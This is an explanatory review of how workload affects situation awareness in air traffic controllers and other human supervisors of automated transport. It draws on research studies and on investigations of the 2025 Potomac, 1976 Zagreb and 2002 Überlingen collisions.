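# Controller overload and the design of human oversight roles in automated transport

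## What controllers do, and what workload and situation awareness mean

Air traffic controllers, rail signallers and remote operators of automated vehicles all direct or monitor several vehicles at once from outside them. Controllers are overloaded when the traffic demands more attention than they have. They lose track of part of it, and may then give a wrong instruction or miss a developing collision. Accident investigators have listed overload among the causes of fatal crashes, and companies that want one person to oversee a fleet of self-driving cars or drones now face the same problem. Some specialists would limit what each person handles, or give controllers automatic warnings and advice. Others would automate the vehicles and have people supervise many at a time, but critics doubt that a human monitor is much of a safeguard.

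### Four jobs

A tower controller works largely by eye from a glass cab above the airfield, with a radar display to help. In busy towers, one controller passes route clearances to departing crews, a ground controller directs taxiing aircraft, and a local controller is responsible for the runways and the air immediately around the airport. Much of the local controller's work is fitting aircraft into gaps in traffic. For example, a departing aircraft has to be clear of a crossing runway before the next arrival reaches it. Some towers add an assistant who watches for conflicts, or a separate position for helicopters. A supervisor can also combine positions so that one person does two of these jobs at once. When a pilot reports seeing other traffic, the controller may approve visual separation, which makes the pilot responsible for avoiding that traffic.

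An en route controller sees aircraft only as symbols on a radar display and is responsible for a sector, a block of airspace with fixed boundaries. Aircraft enter by handoff from a neighbouring sector and leave the same way. In between, the controller assigns headings, altitudes and speeds, listens while the pilot repeats each instruction (the "readback") and checks that the aircraft complies. The controller's main job is to find conflicts before they happen. In the United States in the 1990s, aircraft below 29,000 feet on instrument flight plans had to stay 5 miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, and a controller who let them get closer committed an "operational error". Such errors were rare, and Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload in a Passive Air Traffic*, report 430 at American en route centres in 1993, against some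 37 million aircraft handled.

A rail signaller sets routes for trains by moving points and clearing signals. Trains cannot swerve and need a long distance to stop. An interlocking is a mechanism or computer that blocks unsafe combinations of points and signals, which makes it hard to route two trains into each other in normal operation. The signaller's attention matters most when that protection is partly out of use, such as when a signal has failed and a driver needs spoken authority to pass it, or when a crew is working on the track.

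The remote operator of an automated vehicle sits in a control room with camera views and a map. In remote assistance, the vehicle continues to drive itself and the operator gives advice or permission, such as confirming that it may cross a lane marking to get round a parked lorry. In remote driving, the operator steers and brakes over a data link. In both cases, the operator may have to step in without having followed the vehicle up to that point.

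### Why a traffic count is not enough

Workload is the demand a task places on a person relative to the time and attention that person has. The simplest model of workload, time-line analysis, divides the time the tasks need by the time available. If a controller has one minute for a 20-second handoff, a 25-second exchange with a pilot and a 30-second check for conflicts, the load is 75/60, or 125 percent, and at least one task has to wait. This assumes that people do only one thing at a time, which is too strict. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) points out that a controller can easily talk to a pilot while scanning the radar, but not while listening to a colleague. More refined models therefore add a penalty when two tasks need the same eyes, ears or voice.

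Workload depends on how the aircraft are flying as well as how many there are. Ten aircraft in level flight on parallel routes are far easier to handle than ten of mixed speeds that are climbing and descending around a storm. An early scheme for computing load, which Arad published in 1964, included the share of aircraft changing altitude, the average distance between them, the size of the sector and the number of flights that switched without warning from visual to instrument rules. Radio time also adds to the load, and the National Research Council cites Jorna (1991) for the observation that controllers who spend more than half their time talking to pilots report that their picture of the traffic suffers. Coordination adds work too, which makes it harder to reduce load by splitting a sector in two. Each controller then has fewer aircraft, but also more handoffs to arrange and less time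 to get to know each flight.

Traffic count is still hard to improve on as a measure of workload. Hurst and Rose (1978) had observers rate how busy controllers were on 47 radar sectors around Boston and New York. The ratings followed peak traffic but showed no relation to load factors like Arad's. A later study of 65 sectors, however, found a link between complexity and controller activity. Both studies recorded only what observers could see, so they would have missed the mental effort of a controller silently working out a conflict.

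### Measuring workload

Researchers most often measure workload by asking people to rate it. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire from the 1980s in which a person rates mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand, performance, effort and frustration. NASA explains that the overall score is a weighted average of the six ratings. To set the weights, the person compares all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that mattered more to the workload. A scale's weight *w* is the number of times the person picks it, and with ratings *r* the score is (*w*₁*r*₁ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15.

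Such ratings are weak because people give them afterwards, when they know how things went. Endsley and Rodgers showed 20 working controllers replays of real operational errors and asked how much workload they would have felt if they had been in charge. The controllers gave higher ratings for the moment of the error than for two minutes before it, although the number of aircraft had not risen. The difference was statistically strongest on the performance and frustration scales and much weaker on mental demand and effort, roughly as one would expect if the error had influenced the ratings. Endsley and Rodgers say they cannot tell whether workload caused the errors or the ratings were higher because of the errors.

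Secondary tasks measure workload less directly. The experimenter adds a small extra job, such as responding to a light, and treats worse performance on it as a sign that spare capacity is running out. But the extra job can disturb the main one, and a purely visual job will miss an overload of hearing. Physiological signals such as heart rate, pupil size and brain activity can be recorded continuously without interrupting the controller, but they also respond to stress, movement and lighting, so a change in the signal does not identify its cause. The workload figures in old accident statistics deserve the least trust, because the American investigators who classified operational errors in the 1980s and 1990s estimated workload after the event on a five-point scale whose points nobody had defined.

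### Situation awareness and its three levels

Workload is the demand on a person, and situation awareness is what that person knows about the situation. Mica Endsley, a human factors engineer, defined situation awareness in 1988 as having three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next.

Two flights are approaching a point where their routes cross. Flight A is 14 nautical miles south of it at 24,000 feet, flying north at 420 knots and climbing 1,500 feet a minute. Flight B is 16 nautical miles west of it, flying east at 480 knots and staying at 27,000 feet. At Level 1 of situation awareness, the controller perceives these positions, altitudes and speeds. At Level 2, the controller understands that A has clearance to 30,000 feet, and so will climb through B's altitude on a route that crosses B's. At Level 3, the controller projects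 that both flights will be at the crossing point in two minutes, at 27,000 feet, since A covers 7 miles a minute and B covers 8.

Awareness can fail at any of these points. The controller may not look at A's altitude, or may forget the clearance. Or the controller may know all of this but wrongly assume that A will climb at 2,500 feet a minute, as aircraft of its type usually do, and pass safely 2,000 feet above B. Jones and Endsley (1996) sorted incidents that controllers had reported to NASA's voluntary safety system and placed 69 percent of the failures at Level 1, 19 percent at Level 2 and 12 percent at Level 3. About half of the Level 1 failures were failures to monitor available information, mostly because another task distracted the controller. Voluntary reports are not a representative sample, so the proportions are only a rough guide.

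Endsley devised the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) to test awareness against the facts. The experimenter freezes a simulation at a moment the participant cannot predict, blanks the screens, asks questions about the traffic and scores the answers against the computer's record. Some questions concern Level 1, such as an aircraft's altitude, and others concern Levels 2 and 3, such as which pairs of aircraft will lose separation if they hold their present courses.

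Endsley and Rodgers showed controllers replays of the ten minutes before each of 14 errors, freezing each replay two minutes before the error and again at the error itself. At each freeze, the controllers had to mark the aircraft on an empty map of the sector. On average, they placed 8 of 12.8 aircraft. For the aircraft they remembered, they gave the right altitude 60 percent of the time, the right heading 48 percent and the right speed 28 percent. They identified only 23 percent of the aircraft that were still carrying out an instruction. Performance fell quickly once there were more than about eight to ten aircraft. The number of aircraft accounted for a third of the variation in the share they reported, while their own workload ratings accounted for about 6 percent.

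The controllers identified 86 percent of the pairs of aircraft that had lost or were about to lose separation, and this did not get worse with more traffic, as if they had let the details go to keep track of what mattered most. The results for individual scenarios are less reassuring, because the controllers were much better at recognising a conflict once it had arrived than at anticipating it. Two minutes before the error, at least one of the four controllers watching named the two aircraft involved in only four of the 14 scenarios. At the moment of the error, at least one of the four still missed it in eight scenarios.

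SAGAT does not suit very short tasks, because a freeze would disrupt them too much. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, used self-ratings for that reason. Their 18 participants watched a simulated automated car or drone for about ten seconds before up to three other vehicles converged on it. Participants rated their awareness lower and their workload higher with the drone, which had threats above and below it as well as around it. When a vest vibrated to show where the hazards were, participants rated their awareness higher but not their workload. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, self-ratings follow a person's confidence more closely than the accuracy of what the person knows. Some of the questions also overlap with those in NASA-TLX, which may partly explain the close link the study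 found between workload and the perceived demands of the situation.

### From rising load to error

Controllers adapt to rising load, so at first it does not produce errors. Sperandio (1971) showed that they deal with extra traffic by spending less time on each aircraft. Controllers also drop peripheral tasks, space aircraft further apart, hold them outside the sector or ask a colleague for help. Their work looks normal to an observer, but they have less spare capacity to handle unexpected events.

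As the load grows further, controllers attend to fewer aircraft and to fewer facts about each. Their attention tends to go to whichever aircraft has just called on the radio. They postpone tasks that can wait, many of which are checks, such as confirming that an aircraft told to level off has done so. These checks depend on what psychologists call prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later. The National Research Council notes that controllers rely on physical reminders for this, such as marks on the paper strip for each flight. A controller who is too busy to make the mark will not have that reminder later.

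People fill gaps in what they see and hear with what they expect. They also perceive what they expect quickly and with little effort, which helps as long as pilots do what they normally do. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, her testimony to Congress about the Potomac collision of January 2025, Jennifer Homendy, head of the US accident investigation board, describes how each uneventful use of visual separation strengthens the expectation that the next will go well too. She says this makes a deviation harder to notice, especially under high workload. Similarly, when a pilot reads back the wrong altitude, the controller may hear the correct one.

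Controllers then detect problems more slowly. Homendy cites a 2021 experiment by Crutchfield and colleagues in which expert tower controllers took an average of 14 to 204 seconds to detect abnormal events, depending on the event. The two flights in the example above were 120 seconds from the crossing point. Radar systems have a conflict alert that automatically warns when two aircraft are getting dangerously close, but it may sound when little time remains.

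Last, controllers give worse instructions. Under pressure they treat flights less individually, using standard solutions such as a holding pattern when they might otherwise have worked out a better route, and they pass work to pilots when they can. A controller who sees a conflict late has fewer and rougher options than the slight turn that could have solved it earlier. In one of the 14 errors the controller turned an aircraft too late, and in another the controller forgot an aircraft and then issued an inadequate clearance. Of the 12 cases with a record of whether the controller knew that an error was building, the controller knew but could not prevent it in four and did not know in eight.

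Each link in this sequence is well supported, but the whole sequence is harder to demonstrate. The National Research Council called proof from working control rooms "somewhat elusive", and most recorded errors have occurred in light or moderate traffic. This may be partly because busy periods make up a small part of the working day. Error counts are a poor measure of risk unless they are compared with the hours worked at each traffic level.

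Underload is probably a hazard too. One of the 14 errors happened with only two aircraft in the sector. Boredom reduces alertness, and in laboratory vigilance experiments, people get worse at detecting rare events as the watch goes on, with most of the decline in the first half hour. Watching for rare events is also tiring. Participants report a mental workload comparable to that of problem solving, so a controller with little traffic may still be working hard.

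### Direct control and supervisory control

In direct control, a controller decides on and issues each instruction. In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and steps in when needed. A signaller whose computer sets routes from the timetable supervises for long stretches, and a remote assistance operator is almost always supervising.

The change can reduce workload, though by less than the number of tasks removed would suggest, because somebody still has to check the machine. It may also reduce awareness. The controllers in Endsley and Rodgers' experiment only watched traffic, and they knew less about it than trainees who actively controlled simulated traffic in an earlier experiment by Mogford and Tansley (1991). The trainees scored 82 percent on heading, 73 percent on altitude and 53 percent on speed. The two experiments also differed in other ways,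 so the gap suggests that watching reduces awareness but doesn't establish by how much.

"Supervisory" covers a wide range of arrangements. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels of automation in 1978, in a report on undersea vehicles operated from a distance. In the wording that later became usual, they run approximately as follows:

1. The person does everything, without help from the computer.
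2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it.
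10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

For an overloaded supervisor, the most important step is from level 5, where the machine needs approval to act, to level 6, where it acts unless the supervisor vetoes it. If the supervisor is too busy to respond, the action is stopped at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

A single ladder mostly describes who decides and who acts. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens (2000) therefore separated four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. For the two crossing flights, radar tracking acquires the positions, and a conflict alert analyses them. An advisory tool might select a 20-degree turn for flight B, and a data link could send the turn to the cockpit without a controller speaking. A tower with only a conflict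 alert automates much of the first two functions and leaves the decision to the controller. An automated taxi performs all four functions until it stops and sends a question to a remote operator. The operator may have only seconds to take in a street that the vehicle has been tracking.

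## The Potomac collision of January 2025

On the night of 29 January 2025, a regional jet flying for American Airlines and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died. One controller was handling both aircraft and ten others.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, worked on the case for a year. Its report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), follows the controller's last 20 minutes before the collision almost second by second. Investigators had radar data, the tower's radio recordings and the recorders from both aircraft, so there is little doubt about where the aircraft were or who said what. No instrument recorded what the people in the tower saw, expected or felt, so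 the investigators relied on interviews and earlier research for this, and they qualified many of these conclusions with "likely" or "might".

### A helicopter route beneath an approach path

Most aircraft arriving from the south land on runway 1, the airport's longest. A few use runway 33, which is shorter and points north-west. To reach it, a jet coming up the river leaves the main approach, swings right, then turns left to cross the water just before landing. Pilots call this circling. Helicopter Route 4 ran down the east bank of the river with a ceiling of 200 feet, so it passed under the last part of that path.

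Controllers in this airspace normally had to keep a jet and a helicopter at least 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet vertically. A helicopter on Route 4 could not pass 500 feet below a jet about to land on runway 33. The controller could either make the helicopter wait or approve visual separation, which leaves the helicopter's pilots to avoid the jet and sets no minimum distance. Army pilots who had met traffic for runway 33 told investigators that controllers had made them wait. A former manager said the tower relied on visual separation by pilots "99% of the time".

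The jet was heading for runway 33, on a path across the helicopter route, because the tower needed larger gaps between arrivals on another runway. The tower had asked the radar controllers who feed it traffic to leave four miles between arrivals so that departing aircraft could take off in between. Nine of the sixteen aircraft that landed between 8:15 p.m. and the collision arrived with less space than that. Controllers at the airport often made up the difference by asking arriving crews to switch runways. The crew ahead of the jet declined such a request. The jet's crew accepted one, although the captain told his first officer, "I really don't want to but I guess".

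### Eight aircraft, then twelve

The local controller had been on position for 80 minutes. He was also doing the helicopter controller's job, because an earlier supervisor had combined the two positions at 3:40 that afternoon. He used one radio frequency for airplanes and another for helicopters. Every crew could hear him, but helicopter and airplane crews could not hear each other, so the Black Hawk's crew did not hear the jet's pilots agree to circle to runway 33.

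From the radar and radio records, investigators worked out how many aircraft he had on his frequencies:

| Time before the collision | Airplanes | Helicopters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 13 minutes | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 7 minutes | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3½ minutes | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 90 seconds | 7 | 5 | 12 |

The total fell as low as seven, according to Homendy. The controller told investigators that he was becoming "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision, which fits the first peak of ten. He considered asking for a separate helicopter controller and said he would have if two more helicopters had called. Then one helicopter left, and the traffic felt manageable again.

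Over the next few minutes, the controller's traffic increased by one helicopter and three airplanes. He had based his threshold for asking for help on the number of helicopters, so an increase of mostly airplanes may not have prompted him to ask. The tower's procedures and training documents gave him no guidance on when to ask.

The NTSB reasons that twelve aircraft probably overwhelmed the controller again, since ten had already overwhelmed him a little. The controller, however, recalled thinking that his workload was falling around the time of the collision. If he remembered correctly, he had not noticed his traffic grow by half in under six minutes, which would be about as worrying.

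The radio record gives a better idea of how busy the controller was. Homendy counts 29 transmissions between him and the aircraft on his frequencies in the last two minutes, an average of one every 4.1 seconds. He spent 72 of those 120 seconds (60 percent) talking or listening, compared with 49 percent of the whole 18 minutes before the collision. In the last two minutes, the average transmission lasted about two and a half seconds and the average pause less than two. He had to do all his undistracted looking and thinking in those pauses. His own transmissions rose from about 4.5 a minute earlier in the 18-minute period to 7.7 a minute in the last three minutes.

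During those two minutes, the controller spoke with only six of his twelve aircraft: three helicopters, one airliner on approach and two airplanes on the ground. He did not speak with the jet. Investigators inferred from his radio exchanges that his attention was mostly south and west-south-west of the airport, while the two aircraft were converging to the south-east. They cited research in which controllers' attention followed the aircraft they were talking to. However, a controller can talk to one aircraft while looking at another, so the exchanges are only indirect evidence of where he was looking.

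### The first advisory and the one he postponed

One minute and 57 seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew that the jet, a CRJ, was just south of the Woodrow Wilson Bridge at 1,200 feet and would be circling to runway 33. The aircraft were still 6.5 nautical miles apart. Reception in the helicopter was poor, and its cockpit recorder picked up "for runway 33" without the word "circling". The instructor pilot, who was handling the radio while a second pilot flew, replied that he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, which the controller approved.

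The NTSB concludes that the instructor had not identified the jet and was probably looking at a different airplane. This is an inference, but the evidence for it is strong. Five airplanes were approaching from the south, and from the helicopter each was a point of light in a tight cluster near the horizon. He answered the controller almost at once, and he never pointed the jet out to the other pilot, although the crew had discussed other traffic at length earlier in the flight. Only 5 to 7 percent of arrivals from the south had landed on runway 33 the year before, so he had good reason to expect the traffic to continue straight to runway 1. Another Army instructor admitted to investigators that he had sometimes asked for visual separation before he could see the traffic, because otherwise the tower might make him wait.

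The controller should also have told the jet's crew about the helicopter. He said afterwards that he had meant to do so after more urgent tasks. Based on the two aircraft's speeds, he expected the jet to land before the helicopter reached its path. In terms of Endsley's three levels, he had perceived both aircraft and knew where each was going, but his projection was slightly wrong. The jet was still about 2,500 feet from the runway when the two collided.

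He spent the next minute and a quarter on other aircraft. He cleared an airliner onto runway 1 for immediate take-off, because it had to pass the runway intersection before the jet landed. He told an airplane that had just landed where to leave the runway. Two more helicopters called, and he approved their routes. Several calls overlapped, so crews had to repeat themselves, and one arriving airliner called three times before he dealt with it. Nothing in this sequence would have reminded him of the advisory he still had to give the jet, so he was relying on prospective memory when he had the least attention to spare.

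### The last 26 seconds

The tower's radar system then sounded a conflict alert. The two aircraft were 1.6 miles apart, according to the slides that the head of the investigation's air traffic control group presented to the board, Soper (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*. The recordings give the rest of the sequence:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
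|---|---|
| 26 | The conflict alert begins while the controller is finishing an exchange with another helicopter. |
| 20 | The controller asks the Black Hawk's crew whether they have the jet in sight. |
| 19 | The jet's collision-avoidance system announces traffic. This close to the ground, it does not tell pilots how to manoeuvre. |
| 17 | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet. |
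| 15 | The instructor says he has an aircraft in sight and again asks for visual separation. The controller approves. |
| 6 | The instructor asks the pilot flying to come left. |
| 5 | The arriving airliner calls for the third time, and the controller turns to it. |
| 1 | The jet's pilots pull up sharply. |

Most of the instruction to pass behind the jet never reached the helicopter crew, because one of them pressed a transmit switch for 0.8 seconds while the controller was speaking and blocked the words "two five pass behind that". The controller could not have known this. The instructor did not repeat the instruction, and that omission might have warned him, but the reply sounded like agreement. Even a clear transmission might not have prevented the collision, because it would have left the crew 17 seconds to act, and a crew watching the wrong airplane could have tried to pass behind that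 one.

When the controller realised that the aircraft were too close, he should have issued a safety alert to both crews. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, prescribes wording that gives the other aircraft's position and, where feasible, a turn, climb or descent that ends with the word "immediately". He would have had to work out how far away the jet was and where it would appear from the helicopter's cockpit, then choose a manoeuvre that would not make things worse. Instead, he asked whether the helicopter crew could see the jet, which took none of that work. Homendy's explanation is that he had little time and his mind was already full, so he asked a question because it was easier.

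That explanation is plausible, but nobody could measure how much mental capacity the controller had left. He said he had noticed the conflict and asked the question to make sure the crew still had the jet in sight, which would make it a sensible check on an arrangement he thought was working. The two explanations are compatible, since a busy person has more reason to trust an existing arrangement.

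The controller had asked the person who was mistaken, and he got the same wrong answer as before. If he had said "ten o'clock", the instructor would have known to look left. Instead, the instructor seems to have guessed why the controller was asking. He asked the other pilot to come left, away from the traffic for runway 1. "I think that's why he's asking," he told her, and added that they were out towards the middle of the river.

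### Expectation and detection time

The NTSB thinks the controller was likely using expectation-driven processing, directing his attention according to what he expected to happen. The helicopter crew had said that they could see the jet and would avoid it. The controller had heard such reports many times, and an uneventful pass had nearly always followed, so he could feel comfortable attending to the other ten aircraft.

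Independent evidence suggests that controllers at this tower took such reports for granted. In November 2024, an FAA inspection team heard the local controller tell arriving airplanes that nearby helicopters had them in sight before the helicopter pilots had reported this. The helicopter pilots, in turn, habitually reported traffic in sight early. Wilson (2026), the head of the human performance group, points out in the presentation *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that a controller in this position can overestimate how much a crew knows and underestimate how much help it needs.

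The conflict alert might have overturned the expectation, but controllers were used to hearing it. It was audible behind 18 of the controller's transmissions in the half hour before the collision, and controllers said that it often went off for aircraft that were in no danger. Wilson raises the concern that controllers had become desensitised to it. This controller's message to the helicopter was inadequate, but its timing is little evidence that he had become desensitised, since he sent it about six seconds after the alert began and spent part of that time finishing another exchange.

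Crutchfield and colleagues measured average detection times of 14 to 204 seconds, which the NTSB also cites. A controller who took 14 seconds from the start of the alert to notice the problem would have had 12 seconds left to speak, be understood and have the crew turn. A controller who took 204 seconds would not have noticed in time even counting from the first advisory, 117 seconds before impact. Investigators do not say which events produced the short times and which the long ones, so the study cannot show how quickly a typical controller would have caught this conflict. It does show that competent controllers can take longer than the time available here. Darkness and the aircraft's gradual convergence made detection harder.

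### The assistant and the supervisor

Two other people in the tower could have caught the conflict. Investigators asked all three to rate the traffic around the time of the collision on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Volume | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Local controller | 4 | 3 or 4 |
| Assistant | 3 or 4 | 4 |
| Supervisor | 3 | 2 |

People gave these ratings knowing that the collision had happened, so small differences mean little. Still, the supervisor, who decided whether the local controller needed help, gave the lowest rating for complexity.

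The assistant controller's role was to watch the traffic and warn the local controller of conflicts. Because the local and helicopter control positions were combined, she also had to monitor both radio frequencies. She usually managed traffic flow and was working as assistant to keep her qualification current. In the previous month, she had spent about an hour and a half as assistant and no time as helicopter controller. She told investigators that she had been writing down what the helicopters were doing and looked up when she heard someone exclaim. The NTSB concludes that in the last two minutes before the collision, she should have watched the aircraft and left the notes for later.

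The investigators give two accounts of when she was writing. In their summary of her interview, she turns to her notes after hearing the controller tell the helicopter to pass behind the jet, which would put the writing in the last 17 seconds before the collision. In their analysis, she is already writing when she hears the conflict alert and the controller's question. If the analysis is right, the note-taking helps explain why she missed the aircraft converging. If the interview summary is right, it accounts only for the last few seconds, and her failure to notice the conflict earlier needs another explanation. High workload is one possibility, since she also had to watch every aircraft added to the local controller's traffic. Note-taking was a normal part of her job.

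The supervisor was listening to the local controller over a loudspeaker and looking out the window. He saw the collision but could not later recall the details of the traffic or the conflict alert. He called it a normal night and said there had been no need to split the positions in the hour before the collision, because the tower was working "one helicopter at a time". According to the aircraft counts, the local controller had between three and five helicopters in the last 20 minutes.

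The NTSB attributes this to complacency and too long a period without relief. The supervisor had been in that role since 6:23 p.m., nearly two and a half hours, and had worked in various positions since 4:30 with hardly a break. The investigators cite a simulation by Thackray and Touchstone (1989) in which people on task for more than 90 minutes took longer to detect complex events, such as two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path. They conclude that his alertness had probably declined. But nobody tested it, and the investigators also judged from his sleep and waking hours that he was unlikely to have been fatigued. He described combined positions as standard, and if he saw nothing unusual in the arrangement, he had little reason to keep count of the helicopters. Under the union agreement, controllers should not work more than two hours without a break, but this did not apply to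 supervisors. The investigators recommended extending the limit to them.

The tower nominally had three people watching for conflicts, but they were poor backups for one another. The combined positions added to the workload of both the controller and the assistant. The supervisor was following the traffic largely by listening to the controller's transmissions, so the helicopter crew's assurance would have sounded as convincing to the supervisor as to the controller.

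### Combining the positions

The tower had enough people that night to work the two positions separately. Three certified controllers and a trainee were on break, and the supervisor agreed that he could have called on them. Homendy says the board found that, although the tower was below its staffing target, a staff shortage was not the reason for combining the positions.

The tower's procedures only weakly favoured separating the positions at that hour. Soper traces how the wording on the helicopter position softened from "must be open" in 2016 to "must normally be decombined" by 2023. In 2024 "must" became "should". On weekdays, "should normally" applied until 9:30 p.m., but a supervisor could decide otherwise after considering the weather, staffing and traffic. The 2024 version also dropped the requirement to log the reason for combining positions, so investigators never learned why the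 earlier supervisor had done so. On the day of the collision, the tower had separated the positions for only about 80 minutes.

Some of the tower's controllers thought that combining the positions could improve awareness. One preferred it when there were few helicopters, because he didn't have to coordinate with a colleague and could "build a bigger picture" of the traffic. Others valued having a second controller watching the traffic and the quieter frequency that came with a separate helicopter position, and one said that combining the positions meant constantly dividing attention. These views are compatible, since the case for combining the positions depends on light helicopter traffic and does not apply with five helicopters on frequency.

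With separate positions, one controller would have had seven airplanes 90 seconds before the collision and the other would have had five helicopters. The jet and the Black Hawk would then have been under different controllers, who would have had to coordinate. But the helicopter controller's first listed duty was to keep helicopters away from the airport's arrivals and departures, which did not happen in this case. The NTSB is firm that the positions should have been separate, given the traffic, but says only that the helicopter crew "might" then have received a better and earlier advisory. A helicopter controller would still have heard an experienced pilot report the traffic in sight, and might also have believed him.

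### The probable cause

In its formal statement of probable cause, the NTSB first cites the FAA for failures that began long before the collision: it placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, failed to regularly review the route and the available safety data, and failed to act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. The NTSB also cites the air traffic system for relying too heavily on visual separation to keep traffic moving, without regard for how poorly pilots can see and avoid other aircraft.

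In 2013 a helicopter and an airplane nearly collided at the site of the 2025 collision, and the tower set up a working group in response. Soper reports that the group proposed removing or relocating Route 4 and marking danger points on the charts. The FAA rejected the markings and took no action on the route.

The next cause in the statement is the helicopter crew's failure to keep visual separation. The statement then lists the tower team's failings under "additional causal factors". The team lost situation awareness and performed worse because of the high workload of the combined positions, and it had no process for assessing risks as they arose. As a result, it set the wrong priorities, gave inadequate traffic advisories and issued no safety alerts. The last cause is the Army's failure to make pilots aware of how inaccurate their altimeters could be. The crew probably saw a reading about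 100 feet too low and believed they were under the 200-foot ceiling, when they were at 278 feet on impact. Even at 200 feet, the helicopter would have been much less than the required 500 feet below the jet.

Overload was therefore a cause of the collision, but the helicopter route also ran so close to the approach that a missed warning could lead to one. If the route had kept helicopters clear of the approach, the controller could have forgotten the same advisory without putting the two aircraft on a collision course. A less busy controller might have prevented the collision that night, but the next crew to misidentify a light over the river would still have depended on a controller to prevent another.

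The statement ranks the tower's workload above two of its causes, the airport's arrival rate and the airlines' bunching of flights, which it lists only as contributing factors. In 2023 the radar facility that feeds the airport asked to cut good-weather arrivals on runway 1 from 36 an hour to 32. The tower's operations manager told investigators that district management had called the request "too political". Three weeks after the collision the FAA reduced the rate to 30, and in March 2025 it removed the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts.

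## What other accident investigations found

The controller in the Potomac collision had twelve aircraft on his frequencies. Other controllers have lost track of much less traffic, usually after a second task took their attention. In one case a colleague was late, in another a telephone line was dead, and in a third an emergency had started elsewhere on the airfield. Investigators have disagreed about how much the controllers were to blame.

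### Zagreb: alone during a change of shift

On 10 September 1976 a British Airways Trident and an Inex-Adria DC-9 collided at about 33,000 feet near Zagreb, Yugoslavia, killing all 176 people on board both aircraft. Zagreb's controllers divided their airspace by height, and two people normally worked the upper sector. That morning one left the console to look for the colleague who should have relieved him, and the other worked the sector alone.

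The Trident's crew first called the upper sector at 10:04 GMT, according to the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas DC-9-32 YU-AJR, Friday 10 September 1976*, and the controller asked them to report passing the Zagreb radio beacon at flight level 330, or about 33,000 feet. The DC-9 was climbing towards the same beacon under a different controller. Its crew first contacted the upper-sector controller less than a minute before the collision, when they had almost climbed to the Trident's height. He told them to stay at the height they had reached, saying that an aircraft was crossing ahead at flight level 335. The Trident was actually at 330, the same level at which the DC-9 then levelled off.

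The controller's radar display showed the Trident at flight level 332 or 335. He had confirmed the correct level to its crew ten minutes earlier, but he had only seconds to answer the DC-9 and used the figure on the screen. He spoke to the DC-9 in Serbo-Croatian, so the Trident's crew could not have understood the exchange. He meant his instruction to prevent a collision, but the DC-9 might have been safer if it had kept climbing.

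The first official inquiry into the collision held a controller responsible for failing to follow the correct procedure for separating flights. A second committee annulled that finding, according to NZPA-Reuter's *New report on air disaster* (1982). The committee blamed both aircrews as well as the control centre, and attributed the collision to irregularities in communication between them. The two inquiries chose different failures as the causes of the same collision.

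A change of controllers also contributed to a near-collision in the United States in 1975. The NTSB found that the controller had let secondary duties delay his detection of a conflict that was clearly visible on his radar. He had taken over the sector about a minute earlier with an incomplete briefing.

### Überlingen: one controller at two workstations

Late on 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 freighter and a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner collided at right angles near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. The Swiss company Skyguide controlled that airspace from Zurich. Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU) spent almost two years on the case, and its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) covers the control room in as much detail as the aircraft.

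Skyguide scheduled two controllers for the night shift. For years, one of them had gone to rest in a lounge once traffic thinned out, and management knew about and tolerated this. The controller who stayed did the planning and radar control for all of Zurich's airspace, along with part of the supervisor's job. On the night of the collision, an assistant stayed with him, but she was not qualified to control aircraft.

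Technicians were also reorganising the sectors in the computer system that night. About 20 minutes before the collision, they switched the radar to a fallback mode. This disabled the visual conflict alert and the automatic matching of radar targets to flight plans, and it raised the minimum distance between aircraft from 5 to 7 nautical miles. The controller remembered the new distance but did not realise the visual alert was off. The technicians then asked to switch off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. The controller refused at first because he needed them, but agreed when the departing system manager asked again.

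A delayed Airbus A320 then approached Friedrichshafen, a regional airport that Zurich also served. Neither controller had known about this flight when the second one left to rest. To handle the approach, the remaining controller had to use a second workstation with its own screen and frequency, and move between the two to transmit. The screens used different scales, which made distances easy to misjudge. Zurich's manual required controllers to give an approach their undivided attention.

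While the freighter and the Tupolev were converging at 36,000 feet, the controller tried to telephone the tower at Friedrichshafen, but the backup telephone system did not work either. An assistant found him another number, which also failed. He considered passing the message through Munich, then decided to ask the A320's crew to call the tower themselves.

If the radar had been in its normal mode, a visual alert would have appeared on both of the Zurich controller's screens about two and a half minutes before the collision. A German controller in Karlsruhe did receive an alert, 128 seconds before the collision, and tried eleven times to telephone Zurich. The Zurich controller told the Tupolev to descend about 43 seconds before the collision. The BFU calculated that he had to do so at least 103 seconds before it to keep the required separation.

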